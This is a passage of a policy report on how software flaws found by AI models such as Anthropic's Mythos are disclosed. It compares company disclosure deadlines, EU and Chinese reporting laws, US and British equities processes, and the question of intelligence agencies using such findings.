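Two American developers and the US government largely decide who may use the best models, but they have much less say over what happens after a user finds a flaw. In the earlier example, the Japanese bank that found the flaw, the Canadian maintainer, the German vendor and the Portuguese water company each control part of what happens next.

### Four powers over a finding

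An organisation may have the power to know of a finding, to pass it on, to set the date when the public hears of it, or to require a repair. Mozilla had almost complete control when it found flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview. It maintains the browser, so it could decide whom to tell, write the fixes and publish them when it was ready. A participant has less control over a flaw in code that another organisation maintains. Under Glasswing's terms, as far as they are public, the powers divide as follows:

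| | Know of the flaw | Pass it on | Set the publication date | Require a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flaws it finds, and those partners tell it about | Its own findings | For its own findings | No |
| Participant | Flaws it finds | At its own discretion since May | For its own software; otherwise within disclosure norms | Only in its own software |
| Vendor or maintainer | Once somebody reports the flaw | Within any embargo it has accepted | Can publish early by releasing a patch | Can write a patch but not make operators install it |
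| Operator | Usually at publication | Only once somebody tells it | No | Can install a patch but not make the vendor write one |

Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November six outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them, because people could not process the rest fast enough. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates of flaws that maintainers already knew about. Even so, Anthropic and the six firms probably hold details of thousands of real flaws that maintainers do not know about.

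Nobody in the table can force another organisation to repair its product. A maintainer may accept that a flaw is real but decline to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Some governments have legal powers to demand reports or repairs, but Anthropic can apply pressure only by publishing.

### Anthropic's deadlines

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company itself finds in open-source software, or in commercial software that it has permission to examine. It does not cover flaws that Glasswing partners find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, announced much shorter deadlines for the new year:

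| Step | Reports sent in 2026 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high or critical flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |
| Go to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Release full technical details once a patch exists | After 45 days | After 30 days |

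A coordinator is an organisation that puts finders in touch with vendors and helps them agree on a timetable. Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The old deadlines were based on how fast people write fixes, but models now help to write them. The deadlines were also based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic is seeing more cases in which different people do.

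Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the same kind of flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to tell all their maintainers before it publishes. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. From January, a rating of "medium" instead of "high" will bring 15 more days, so maintainers will have some control over the publication date.

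The most important exception for cross-border infrastructure covers software that is hard to update. Anthropic expects some flaws in critical infrastructure, and some that require a change to an internet standard, to take longer than 45 days to fix, and it will agree on a timetable for these with the vendor. The policy gives operators no part in that negotiation, although they will be running the vulnerable equipment in the meantime.

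The new deadlines also do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic had not specified which deadline these findings follow. This could affect many reports. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

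Anthropic has been reluctant to enforce even the 90-day limit. In November it was still holding back serious flaws that had passed the deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. By its own count, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms, so the true repair rate is higher. But if Anthropic enforces a 30-day limit, it will probably publish many flaws that have no patch.

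### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI has not committed to a fixed disclosure deadline. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if it has credible evidence of attacks or can't reach the vendor, or if the vendor is unlikely to act. It may also publish to protect its own security or property.

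The policy also lets OpenAI report a flaw to government bodies and national response teams, in the United States or abroad, without the vendor's consent. It can do this as well as telling the vendor, or instead. A German vendor could therefore learn of a flaw in its product from an American agency. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software, so it can protect its own systems before others know of the flaw.

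Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, gives vendors the least control. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish each flaw exactly 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero has also abolished the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a patch. It reasons that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the delay only gave users a false sense of security. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before releasing full details.

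The two also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, which do more damage if attackers find them. Silvanovich objects that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, and gives all flaws the same deadline. Anthropic's approach makes better use of engineers who can't fix everything at once, but it can lead to disputes over severity ratings.

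Project Zero chose to shorten its deadline gradually after consulting vendors, who warned that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still speeding up their repairs. The vendors also feared that engineers would put flaws with short deadlines ahead of more dangerous ones, or give up on deadlines they considered impossible. These warnings apply more strongly to Anthropic, which will go straight to a 30-day deadline one year before Project Zero reaches it.

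### The May 2026 change to Glasswing's terms

When Glasswing began, partners could share information with each other, but their contracts limited what they could tell outsiders. In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and decide whether to share findings, good practice, tools or code. Permitted recipients include security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Partners must still follow "responsible-disclosure norms", a phrase that leaves a good deal to their judgement.

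An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). The spokesperson said partners had asked for confidentiality, and Anthropic had written it into its agreements to supply the model. Partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and feared that attackers would target them. Anthropic said it had since adapted the terms so that important information could spread beyond the programme "for maximum defensive impact".

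This explanation is plausible, because a company with hundreds of unrepaired flaws has good reason to want them kept quiet. But a term that protects one partner's secrets can also prevent another partner from warning a hospital that uses the same software. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 18 May, arguing that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

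The letter can't have caused the change, since Anthropic had started informing partners the week before. Regulators may have had more influence. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* said that financial regulators had been privately pressing to receive findings. The regulators following the issue included the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and several in Asia, most of which had no access to Mythos.

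As reported, the new terms do not restrict recipients by nationality. The Japanese bank could therefore warn a Portuguese regulator without asking Anthropic, but it does not have to, and the regulator gains no right to ask. Governments and companies outside the programme still depend on a participant realising that a flaw affects them and choosing to tell them.

### Drawing the circle when many vendors are affected

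Disclosure is fairly simple when one finder reports a flaw to one vendor. It is much harder when many vendors use the flawed component, because they need different amounts of time to repair their products and each can disrupt the others' timetables.

*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) sets out how to handle vulnerabilities that involve several parties. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, developed the guidelines with an agency of the US Commerce Department. The guidelines distinguish upstream vendors, which supply components, from downstream vendors, which build those components into their products. Peer vendors work at the same level, for example by making competing versions of the same technology.

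The upstream vendor has to write the fix, and downstream vendors have to add it to their products and test it. Peer vendors need to know about the flaw because one vendor's published patch may show attackers where to look in another's product. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass information to programs. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked how widely it had spread. In 2016, after attackers had begun to use it, an investigation produced 14 catalogue entries for affected software.

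Vendors can also leave others exposed by fixing a flaw without announcing it. In June 2015 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a flaw but did not recognise it as a security problem until 11 months later. During that time, vendors that had moved to the newest version were protected, but those that copied over only the announced security fixes were not. Something similar can happen with Anthropic's findings, because the company lets maintainers decide whether to issue a security advisory, and some have released fixes without one.

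*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) describes how to choose whom to tell about a flaw, and when. Manion, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, said finders should start with the vendors that made the flawed component and can change it, then tell downstream vendors. In rare cases, he said, finders should also tell major service providers, critical infrastructure companies and national response teams before publication, so that essential services keep running and operators can get the patches.

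Each organisation told of a finding may be able to repair or protect a system, but it could also leak the finding. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per month of leaking it, independently of the others. If *n* organisations keep it secret for *t* months, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^(*nt*). That chance is about 45% for ten organisations over six months, and the same for 60 organisations over one month. The 1% is invented and real organisations differ widely, but the formula shows why telling more organisations requires a shorter embargo, as Manion recommended from experience.

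Independent rediscovery is a further risk, which grows with the length of the embargo but not with the number of organisations told. The more likely rediscovery becomes, the stronger the case for telling more people and publishing sooner.

Manion knew of only a few cases, out of tens of thousands over 30 years, in which an organisation leaked what CERT/CC had told it in confidence. This suggests that finders could often safely tell more people than they do. But he could count only the leaks that were discovered, and an intelligence service that used a flaw would have strong reason to keep that secret.

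Another way to reduce the risk is to share less. FIRST describes a limited public notice that states the affected product, the worst possible damage and where details will appear, without hinting at how the flaw works. In April 2016, for instance, OpenSSL's maintainers announced that they would fix several serious flaws five days later, which gave users time to assign staff and find the affected machines.

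### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre were design flaws in nearly all modern processors. They let one program read another's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. They were especially dangerous in cloud computing, where customers share machines. Researchers at Google's Project Zero and several universities discovered them independently, and the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM learned of them in June 2017.

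SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarised what seven companies later told Congress. Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the affected companies and extended it well beyond its usual 90 days because the repairs were complex. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January, after outside experts noticed that operating system makers were preparing unusual patches.

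None of the seven companies had warned CERT/CC or its government counterpart, US-CERT. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) learned of the flaws from the news, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which republished a Wall Street Journal report. IBM, which was not one of the seven, was the only company to report contacting the US government before publication, according to Senator John Thune in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

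Several Chinese companies knew about Spectre and Meltdown before the flaws became public. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Intel had told a small group of customers that included Alibaba and Lenovo. Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said his staff had confirmed that the telecoms company Huawei also knew in advance. Intel said it had meant to brief the US government but ran out of time when the news broke early. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reported that Intel had had six months to do so, and that ARM had told some of its customers within ten days.

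Witnesses at the committee's July 2018 hearing thought it likely that the Chinese companies had passed the information to their government (Defense One, *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US*, 2018). They inferred this from the companies' ties to Beijing. The accounts of the hearing mention no evidence that China received the information or used it.

Senators were angry that Washington had been left out, but they heard little support for excluding foreign companies. Thune accepted that involving Huawei was "perhaps necessary". Defense One quoted Manion as telling the senators that "the internet doesn't stop at national borders". He thought vendors would find it difficult to avoid telling people abroad, and almost impossible to control those people's relations with their own governments. A company that makes or runs millions of affected machines has to prepare repairs,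 whichever country it is based in.

Manion judged the process reasonably successful, because the chipmakers had cooperated with their rivals and large service providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and too little about the people who would have to respond. Joyent, a smaller cloud company, had to start work on repairs after its competitors had already had six months to work on theirs. Some of the hurried updates stopped computers from starting, and one for older versions of Windows let any user take complete control of the machine.

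In January 2018, a House committee had also written to ask the companies why they had kept energy, health and manufacturing firms outside the embargo (Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo*, 2018). Intel replied that the risk to most industrial control systems was probably low. Even if it was, the operators of those systems needed time, because Manion advised them not to install the updates without extensive testing. After the hearing, Thune and the House committee's chairman, Greg Walden, complained in a letter that late notice could greatly increase the danger to companies that have to test patches at length (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018).

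Senator Maggie Hassan suggested requiring companies that supply equipment to the US government to tell DHS promptly about flaws that could weaken federal systems. Manion focused more on coordination between countries. CERT/CC already shared some findings with coordinators linked to the governments of Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and he suggested making that network more formal. He also suggested that national response teams could join a group whose members promised to respect embargoes. He doubted that a single global coordinator could handle the number of cases.

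Hassan's idea would have dealt with the US government's complaint, but if every large government customer copied it, vendors would have to tell dozens of governments during every embargo. Manion said vendors already struggled to decide which governments to tell, since a government can be both a customer and a regulator. He suggested choosing those that vendors trusted to keep the information secret and use it only for defence. Microsoft already ran a programme that told qualifying governments about flaws five days before publication. It would not have helped in this case, because the news broke six days before the planned publication date, a day before those governments would have been told.

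### A flaw in grid controllers used in twelve countries

Suppose a Swedish electricity company in an AI cyber defence programme finds a flaw in an open-source library. Three vendors build the library into their grid controllers, and 60 other electricity companies in twelve countries, including Sweden, use those controllers. An attacker who can reach a controller over a network could use the flaw to cut off power. The library's maintainer needs two weeks to write a patch, and the vendors need another six weeks to add the patch to their products and test it.

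If the Swedish company tells the maintainer and vendors first, only those who can write the fix will know about the flaw, and operators will get a tested update when they learn of it. The company may know of only one of the vendors, since no outsider can see everyone who uses a library. FIRST recommends that a vendor that receives such a report pass it to the library's maintainer or a coordinator, who can look for the other vendors. The maintainer also has to keep the patch private until all three vendors are ready.

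The main drawback is that 60 companies run vulnerable controllers for two months without knowing it. Some of them could have disconnected the controllers from outside networks in an afternoon, as the Swedish company can with its own.

The Swedish company could instead tell the governments first. National agencies may know which companies use the controllers and which supply hospitals. They can warn those companies in their own language and send specialists to help. But an agency can't write the patch, and it may have colleagues in intelligence who would like to use the flaw. If the company tells only Sweden's agency, the other eleven countries depend on Sweden to pass the warning on. If the company tells all twelve, it may be informing a government it does not trust.

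Telling all the operators at once is the fairest choice, and lets them all block outside connections and watch for attacks from the first day. But they would have no patch for eight weeks, and some might make hurried changes that interrupt the power supply. Telling more organisations also makes a leak much more likely. At the invented rate of 1% per organisation per month, the chance of a leak within two months is about 10% if only the finder, the maintainer and the vendors know. It rises to 29% if the twelve agencies also know, and to 73% if the 60 operators know but the agencies do not.

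The best order depends on what each recipient can do with the information. The maintainer and vendors need the full details immediately, because nobody else can write the repair. Operators and agencies could do most of their preparation with far less detail. A week before publication, they could all receive a notice that names the controllers, advises them to restrict outside connections and gives the date of the update. The chance of the full details leaking would stay at about 10%, and no government would hear before another. If one of the twelve governments seemed likely to misuse the warning, the vendors could send it directly to the operators in that country.

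If attacks began during the eight weeks, secrecy would no longer protect anyone, and all the operators would need to know about the flaw immediately, with or without a patch. The Swedish company could propose this plan but not enforce it. The maintainer might publish the patch as soon as it was ready, and then the other 60 companies would need the warning that day.

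## What governments may demand, keep secret or use

In the grid controller example, the Swedish company could choose which governments to tell, but a government can legally require a vendor to report a flaw, as the EU and China both do. A government can also keep a flaw secret from the vendor, which leaves it unrepaired, or use it to break into a foreign target's systems. The same state may do all three, but different rules apply to each. A law that requires a report might not cover what officials can do with it afterwards.

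### The EU's duty to report flaws under attack

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of them apply only from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They bind any manufacturer that sells there, wherever it is based. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send three reports:

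| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | The product and, if known, the EU countries where it is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after learning of the exploitation | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A full description, its severity, and details of the fix |

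The manufacturer files all three reports on a platform run by ENISA, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The reports go to ENISA and to the national response team of the country where the company makes most of its security decisions. That team forwards them to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't tell users in time, the response teams may do so.

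The duty covers only "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. A finding from Mythos does not meet this test, even if the model has built a working exploit. The Act's preamble says that flaws discovered through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. Anyone may report such a flaw voluntarily, but ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* said in August that the platform would not offer voluntary reporting until some time after its launch.

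Most findings from an AI cyber defence programme therefore fall outside the duty until somebody attacks. Strict deadlines then apply. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) advises clients that a customer's complaint or a news report can trigger the deadlines, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

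The national team that first receives a report can delay forwarding it in exceptional circumstances, for example if a fix is about to arrive and forwarding the report would do more harm than good. In rarer cases, such as when sharing the details would harm a member state's essential interests, ENISA itself receives only an outline at first. A separate law sets the conditions for delay, and ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) identifies it as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881.

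While the Act was under negotiation in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments would accumulate unrepaired flaws and might use them for spying, and called for an explicit ban on such use. The final Act requires confidentiality and limits the sharing of unrepaired flaws to people who need to know, but its reporting articles contain no such ban. The order of the reports reduces the danger, because a manufacturer need not describe a flaw fully until a fix or workaround exists. An intelligence service would also gain less from a flaw that somebody else is already using, since the victims may soon notice.

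### China's two-day rule

China requires reports much earlier. Its rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. According to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a company that provides a hardware or software product must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it or a patch exists. The company must also tell the supplier of any flawed component and help customers who need to take action.

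People and organisations that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it, except through a joint assessment with the provider and the authorities. They also may not give undisclosed vulnerability information to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell a German vendor about a flaw in its pump controller, but not the Portuguese water company that uses the controller.

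Summaries of the rules often overstate the reporting duty. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a duty to report all discovered vulnerabilities, and The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) extends it to any vulnerability discovered in China. Duan and Xie say that the two-day deadline binds only the product's provider and that the government merely encourages others to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also places the duty on vendors. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) assigns it to network operators, but Duan and Xie mention only a duty for operators to check and repair flaws.

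A Chinese company may feel obliged to report more than the text requires. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the open-source library Log4j, and told the American foundation that maintains the library. MIIT then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the two-day duty did not obviously apply. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that MIIT may have relied on the new rules or on a clause in a contract. Either way, the suspension gave other Chinese companies a reason to report flaws in foreign software too.

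The rules appear to be unchanged since 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force, and Chambers treats them as current. But China's legislature amended the law above them in October 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the amended version. The fines that Duan and Xie list, up to 500,000 yuan for a provider that refuses to comply or causes serious harm, predate the amendment and may be out of date.

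It is harder to establish what the Chinese government does with the reports. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The researcher Dakota Cary told The Record that the arrangement was like requiring American companies to report flaws to CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, and then making the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) partners in its database. A Microsoft report in 2022 linked the rules to a rise in Chinese groups' use of previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that link, but the rise alone cannot show that any particular flaw came from a company's report.

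### One finding under both laws

Suppose the German vendor uses Mythos to scan its pump controller and confirms a serious flaw at nine o'clock on Monday morning. It sells the controller throughout the EU and through a subsidiary in Shanghai that counts as a provider under the Chinese rules. The vendor and its subsidiary would have these duties:

| | No known attack | Attackers are already using the flaw |
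|---|---|---|
| EU | No mandatory report | Early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and notification by 9:00 on Thursday |
| China | Report to MIIT by Wednesday | Report to MIIT by Wednesday |
| Users | In China, tell customers who need to act | As before, and in the EU tell affected users |

If nobody has exploited the flaw, the Chinese ministry still learns of it within two days, but no European authority has to be told. The vendor can correct this imbalance by voluntarily telling the German response team. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (*Get Ready*, 2026) expect the EU's rules to create similar pressure, because a company that must tell European regulators may find it hard to refuse other governments.

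The table assumes that the subsidiary knows about the flaw. If only engineers in Germany know, the vendor could argue that the Shanghai company has nothing to report yet. Duan and Xie do not discuss whether a parent company's knowledge counts. The vendor therefore has a reason to leave its Chinese staff out of the repair until the patch is ready, although some of them may know the product best. Chinese utilities would then have no time to prepare. The vendor would also take a legal risk, because MIIT could later ask when the company first knew.

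The case is harder if the Shanghai engineers find the flaw themselves and see signs of an attack. The limit on sharing abroad could apply to them as finders, but they may tell the German company because it makes the controller. The German company then has 24 hours to file the EU's early warning. To satisfy both laws, the vendor should file that warning from Germany and have its Shanghai team send the report to MIIT. It should also have a Chinese lawyer confirm beforehand that the exception covers communication within the group, because there will be little time to ask once the flaw is found.

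### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

The United States has no general law that makes vendors report every new flaw to the government. Its equities process covers flaws the government already knows about, under a charter the White House published in November 2017, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. "Equities" means the interests of different agencies. The NSA may want to use a flaw to collect intelligence, while the Treasury worries about banks that run the same software.

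The review board has ten members: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. An agency that discovers a flaw submits it to the secretariat, which informs the other members within one business day. They then have five business days to declare an interest and recommend either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. If they cannot agree, the board votes. When the board decides to disclose, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. At least once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

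The charter groups the criteria under four headings:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the government has another way to get the same result.
- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
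- International partnerships: what would happen to its relations with other countries in the same event.

According to the charter, disclosure is expected to be in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Recorded Future describes the process as generally favouring disclosure and designed to be transparent. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had withheld after an earlier review. The government did not reveal how many flaws it was still withholding, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it discloses.

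Foreign users have no representative on the board. The board might count the Portuguese water company's exposure when it considers how widely a product is used, and the State Department could raise it. But the charter's stated purpose includes protecting American infrastructure and the US economy, and its section on international considerations is about diplomatic damage if a secret comes out. A flaw that endangered many foreign utilities but few American ones would have weaker advocates than a flaw that endangered many American utilities but few foreign ones.

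### Would a finding from an AI programme enter the process?

The charter predates models like Mythos, but its definitions fairly clearly exclude from the board's review any vulnerability that Anthropic or a Glasswing partner reports to the vendor first. A vulnerability enters the process only if a government agency has newly discovered it and it is not publicly known. The charter counts a vulnerability as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody has published it.

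If a partner tells a US agency first, the flaw could enter the process. The charter exempts flaws that come from security research or incident response and are meant for rapid disclosure. Under the charter, agreements with foreign or private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, may also restrict what the government can do with a vulnerability. A company could use such an agreement to stop officials from sharing its finding. If a contractor sold the government a flaw on condition that it stayed secret, the agreement could also prevent an agency from warning the vendor.

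If the NSA finds a flaw by running the model itself, the flaw should enter the process unless the agency plans to disclose it quickly or an agreement keeps it out. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 open-source flaws for Anthropic, more than 150 times as many as the government disclosed in 2023. If an agency found flaws at even a tenth of that rate, officials from ten bodies could not study each one in five days. They would have to let software sort the findings or adopt general rules, such as always disclosing flaws in medical equipment.

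The definition of "publicly known" also leaves a gap. It prevents an agency from keeping a flaw secret from the vendor, but not from using the flaw before operators install the patch. An agency that heard about the grid controller flaw during the eight-week embargo could use it against a foreign grid without review by the equities board. Other laws and approvals govern such an operation, but they do not require anyone to weigh the interests of the 60 electricity companies still waiting for a patch.

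### How Britain decides

In 2018 GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an account of its own equities process, which also starts from the position that disclosure is usually right. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first. If they do not agree to disclose it, the case goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC, with members from other agencies and departments. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the process, and can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and the Foreign Secretary. At least once a year, the board reviews decisions to keep a flaw secret.

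British officials weigh whether a flaw can be fixed, how much risk it poses to users, and how much the intelligence is needed. Defence has more formal influence than in the American process, where the NSA runs the secretariat. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the people responsible for defence work for the same agency as those who want to use a flaw. The US board has more members with no spying role, such as the Commerce Department, while in Britain a judge-led watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the process from outside.

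GCHQ excludes some flaws from its review of whether to disclose them, including flaws in products that the vendor no longer supports. This particularly affects infrastructure, because utilities often keep old equipment. Even without a patch, an operator who knew of a flaw could disconnect the equipment from outside networks.

GCHQ also excludes from its review any flaw that an international partner considered in a similar way before sharing it. Because of this rule and the American exception for partners' agreements, two countries could hold a flaw when only one has weighed the risks. If the NSA kept a flaw secret but shared it with GCHQ, Britain would not have to consider whether its hospitals were more exposed than American ones.

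Neither government has publicly explained how it treats findings from AI programmes. In Britain, a finding by BT would be BT's to report unless it gave the finding to GCHQ. AISI is a government body but not an intelligence agency, so the treatment of its findings would depend on what it passes on.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Companies can respond to reporting laws by sharing less with some recipients. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws before the monthly patches come out, so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. The details could include proof-of-concept code, which shows how to trigger the flaw.

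In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but they were incomplete, and attackers soon found ways round them. Microsoft dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before the release, and attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

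Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, pointed out that Microsoft had sent members of the programme information on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. In August Microsoft confirmed to Bloomberg that it had limited access for companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments. These companies would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, and would get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

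The early attacks, Microsoft's attribution of them and the new restriction are on the public record, but the leak is still a suspicion. Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation and named no member as the source. The timing of the first attempts makes a leak plausible, but the attackers could also have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from another source. Even a proven leak would not show that the Chinese government had demanded the information. Microsoft had reason for concern because in 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking details of a Windows flaw.

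The restriction is also broader than the law that prompted it. As written, China's two-day reporting duty covers only a company's own products, so a Chinese security firm would not have to report a flaw in SharePoint. The Alibaba case suggests why Microsoft might not rely on that distinction. But Chinese customers of the restricted firms now get weaker protection on the day a patch appears.

Microsoft's wording could in theory cover Europe as well, since the EU now requires vendors to report some vulnerabilities to governments. The two duties differ enough to justify different treatment. A European security company that learned of an unexploited Windows flaw would have no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to report it. AI developers that copy Microsoft's approach would need to ask which flaws a country's reporting law covers, how much detail it requires and who sees the report, not just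 whether the law exists.

### Helping foreign defenders while attacking foreign targets

The US government helps decide which foreign organisations may use Anthropic's highest tier, and it also conducts cyber operations abroad. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into networks, and protects the US government's most sensitive systems. Suppose it discovers that a rival state's water system also uses the German vendor's pump controller. Telling the vendor about the flaw would make the water supply safer in both Portugal and the rival state. If the NSA kept quiet, it would still have a way into the rival's system, but Portugal would remain exposed without knowing it.

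In April Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. In June the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency use Mythos. Chatham House wrote that the engineers were reportedly helping with operations against adversaries, and one headline read *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, cautions that it was unclear whether the engineers or the model were taking an active part in hacking.

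The only official reply in these accounts concerns a different claim. Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into classified systems during testing. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026) reports that a US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Rudd had meant authorised tests of the government's own networks. The official added that the NSA had access through Project Glasswing and that the aim was to find flaws before attackers did. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that this was a test and not an outside breach.

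The official's account is good evidence that the NSA used Mythos for defence, but it does not cover whether the agency also used the model against foreign targets. Only anonymous sources have claimed that it did. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency lost access to the newer model in the June shutdown, along with everyone else.

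Anthropic may have limited power to restrict a government customer to defensive work. Chatham House reports that a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A foreign participant therefore cannot assume that every member of a programme described as "defence" is bound to defensive work. The same concern applies to Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse with a military partner.

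Supporters of combining offensive and defensive work in one agency argue that people who break into systems best understand how to protect them. In January 2020, for example, the NSA reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft patched it. An agency with no offensive work might never have looked for it. An intelligence service can also see foreign attackers at work and warn their targets.

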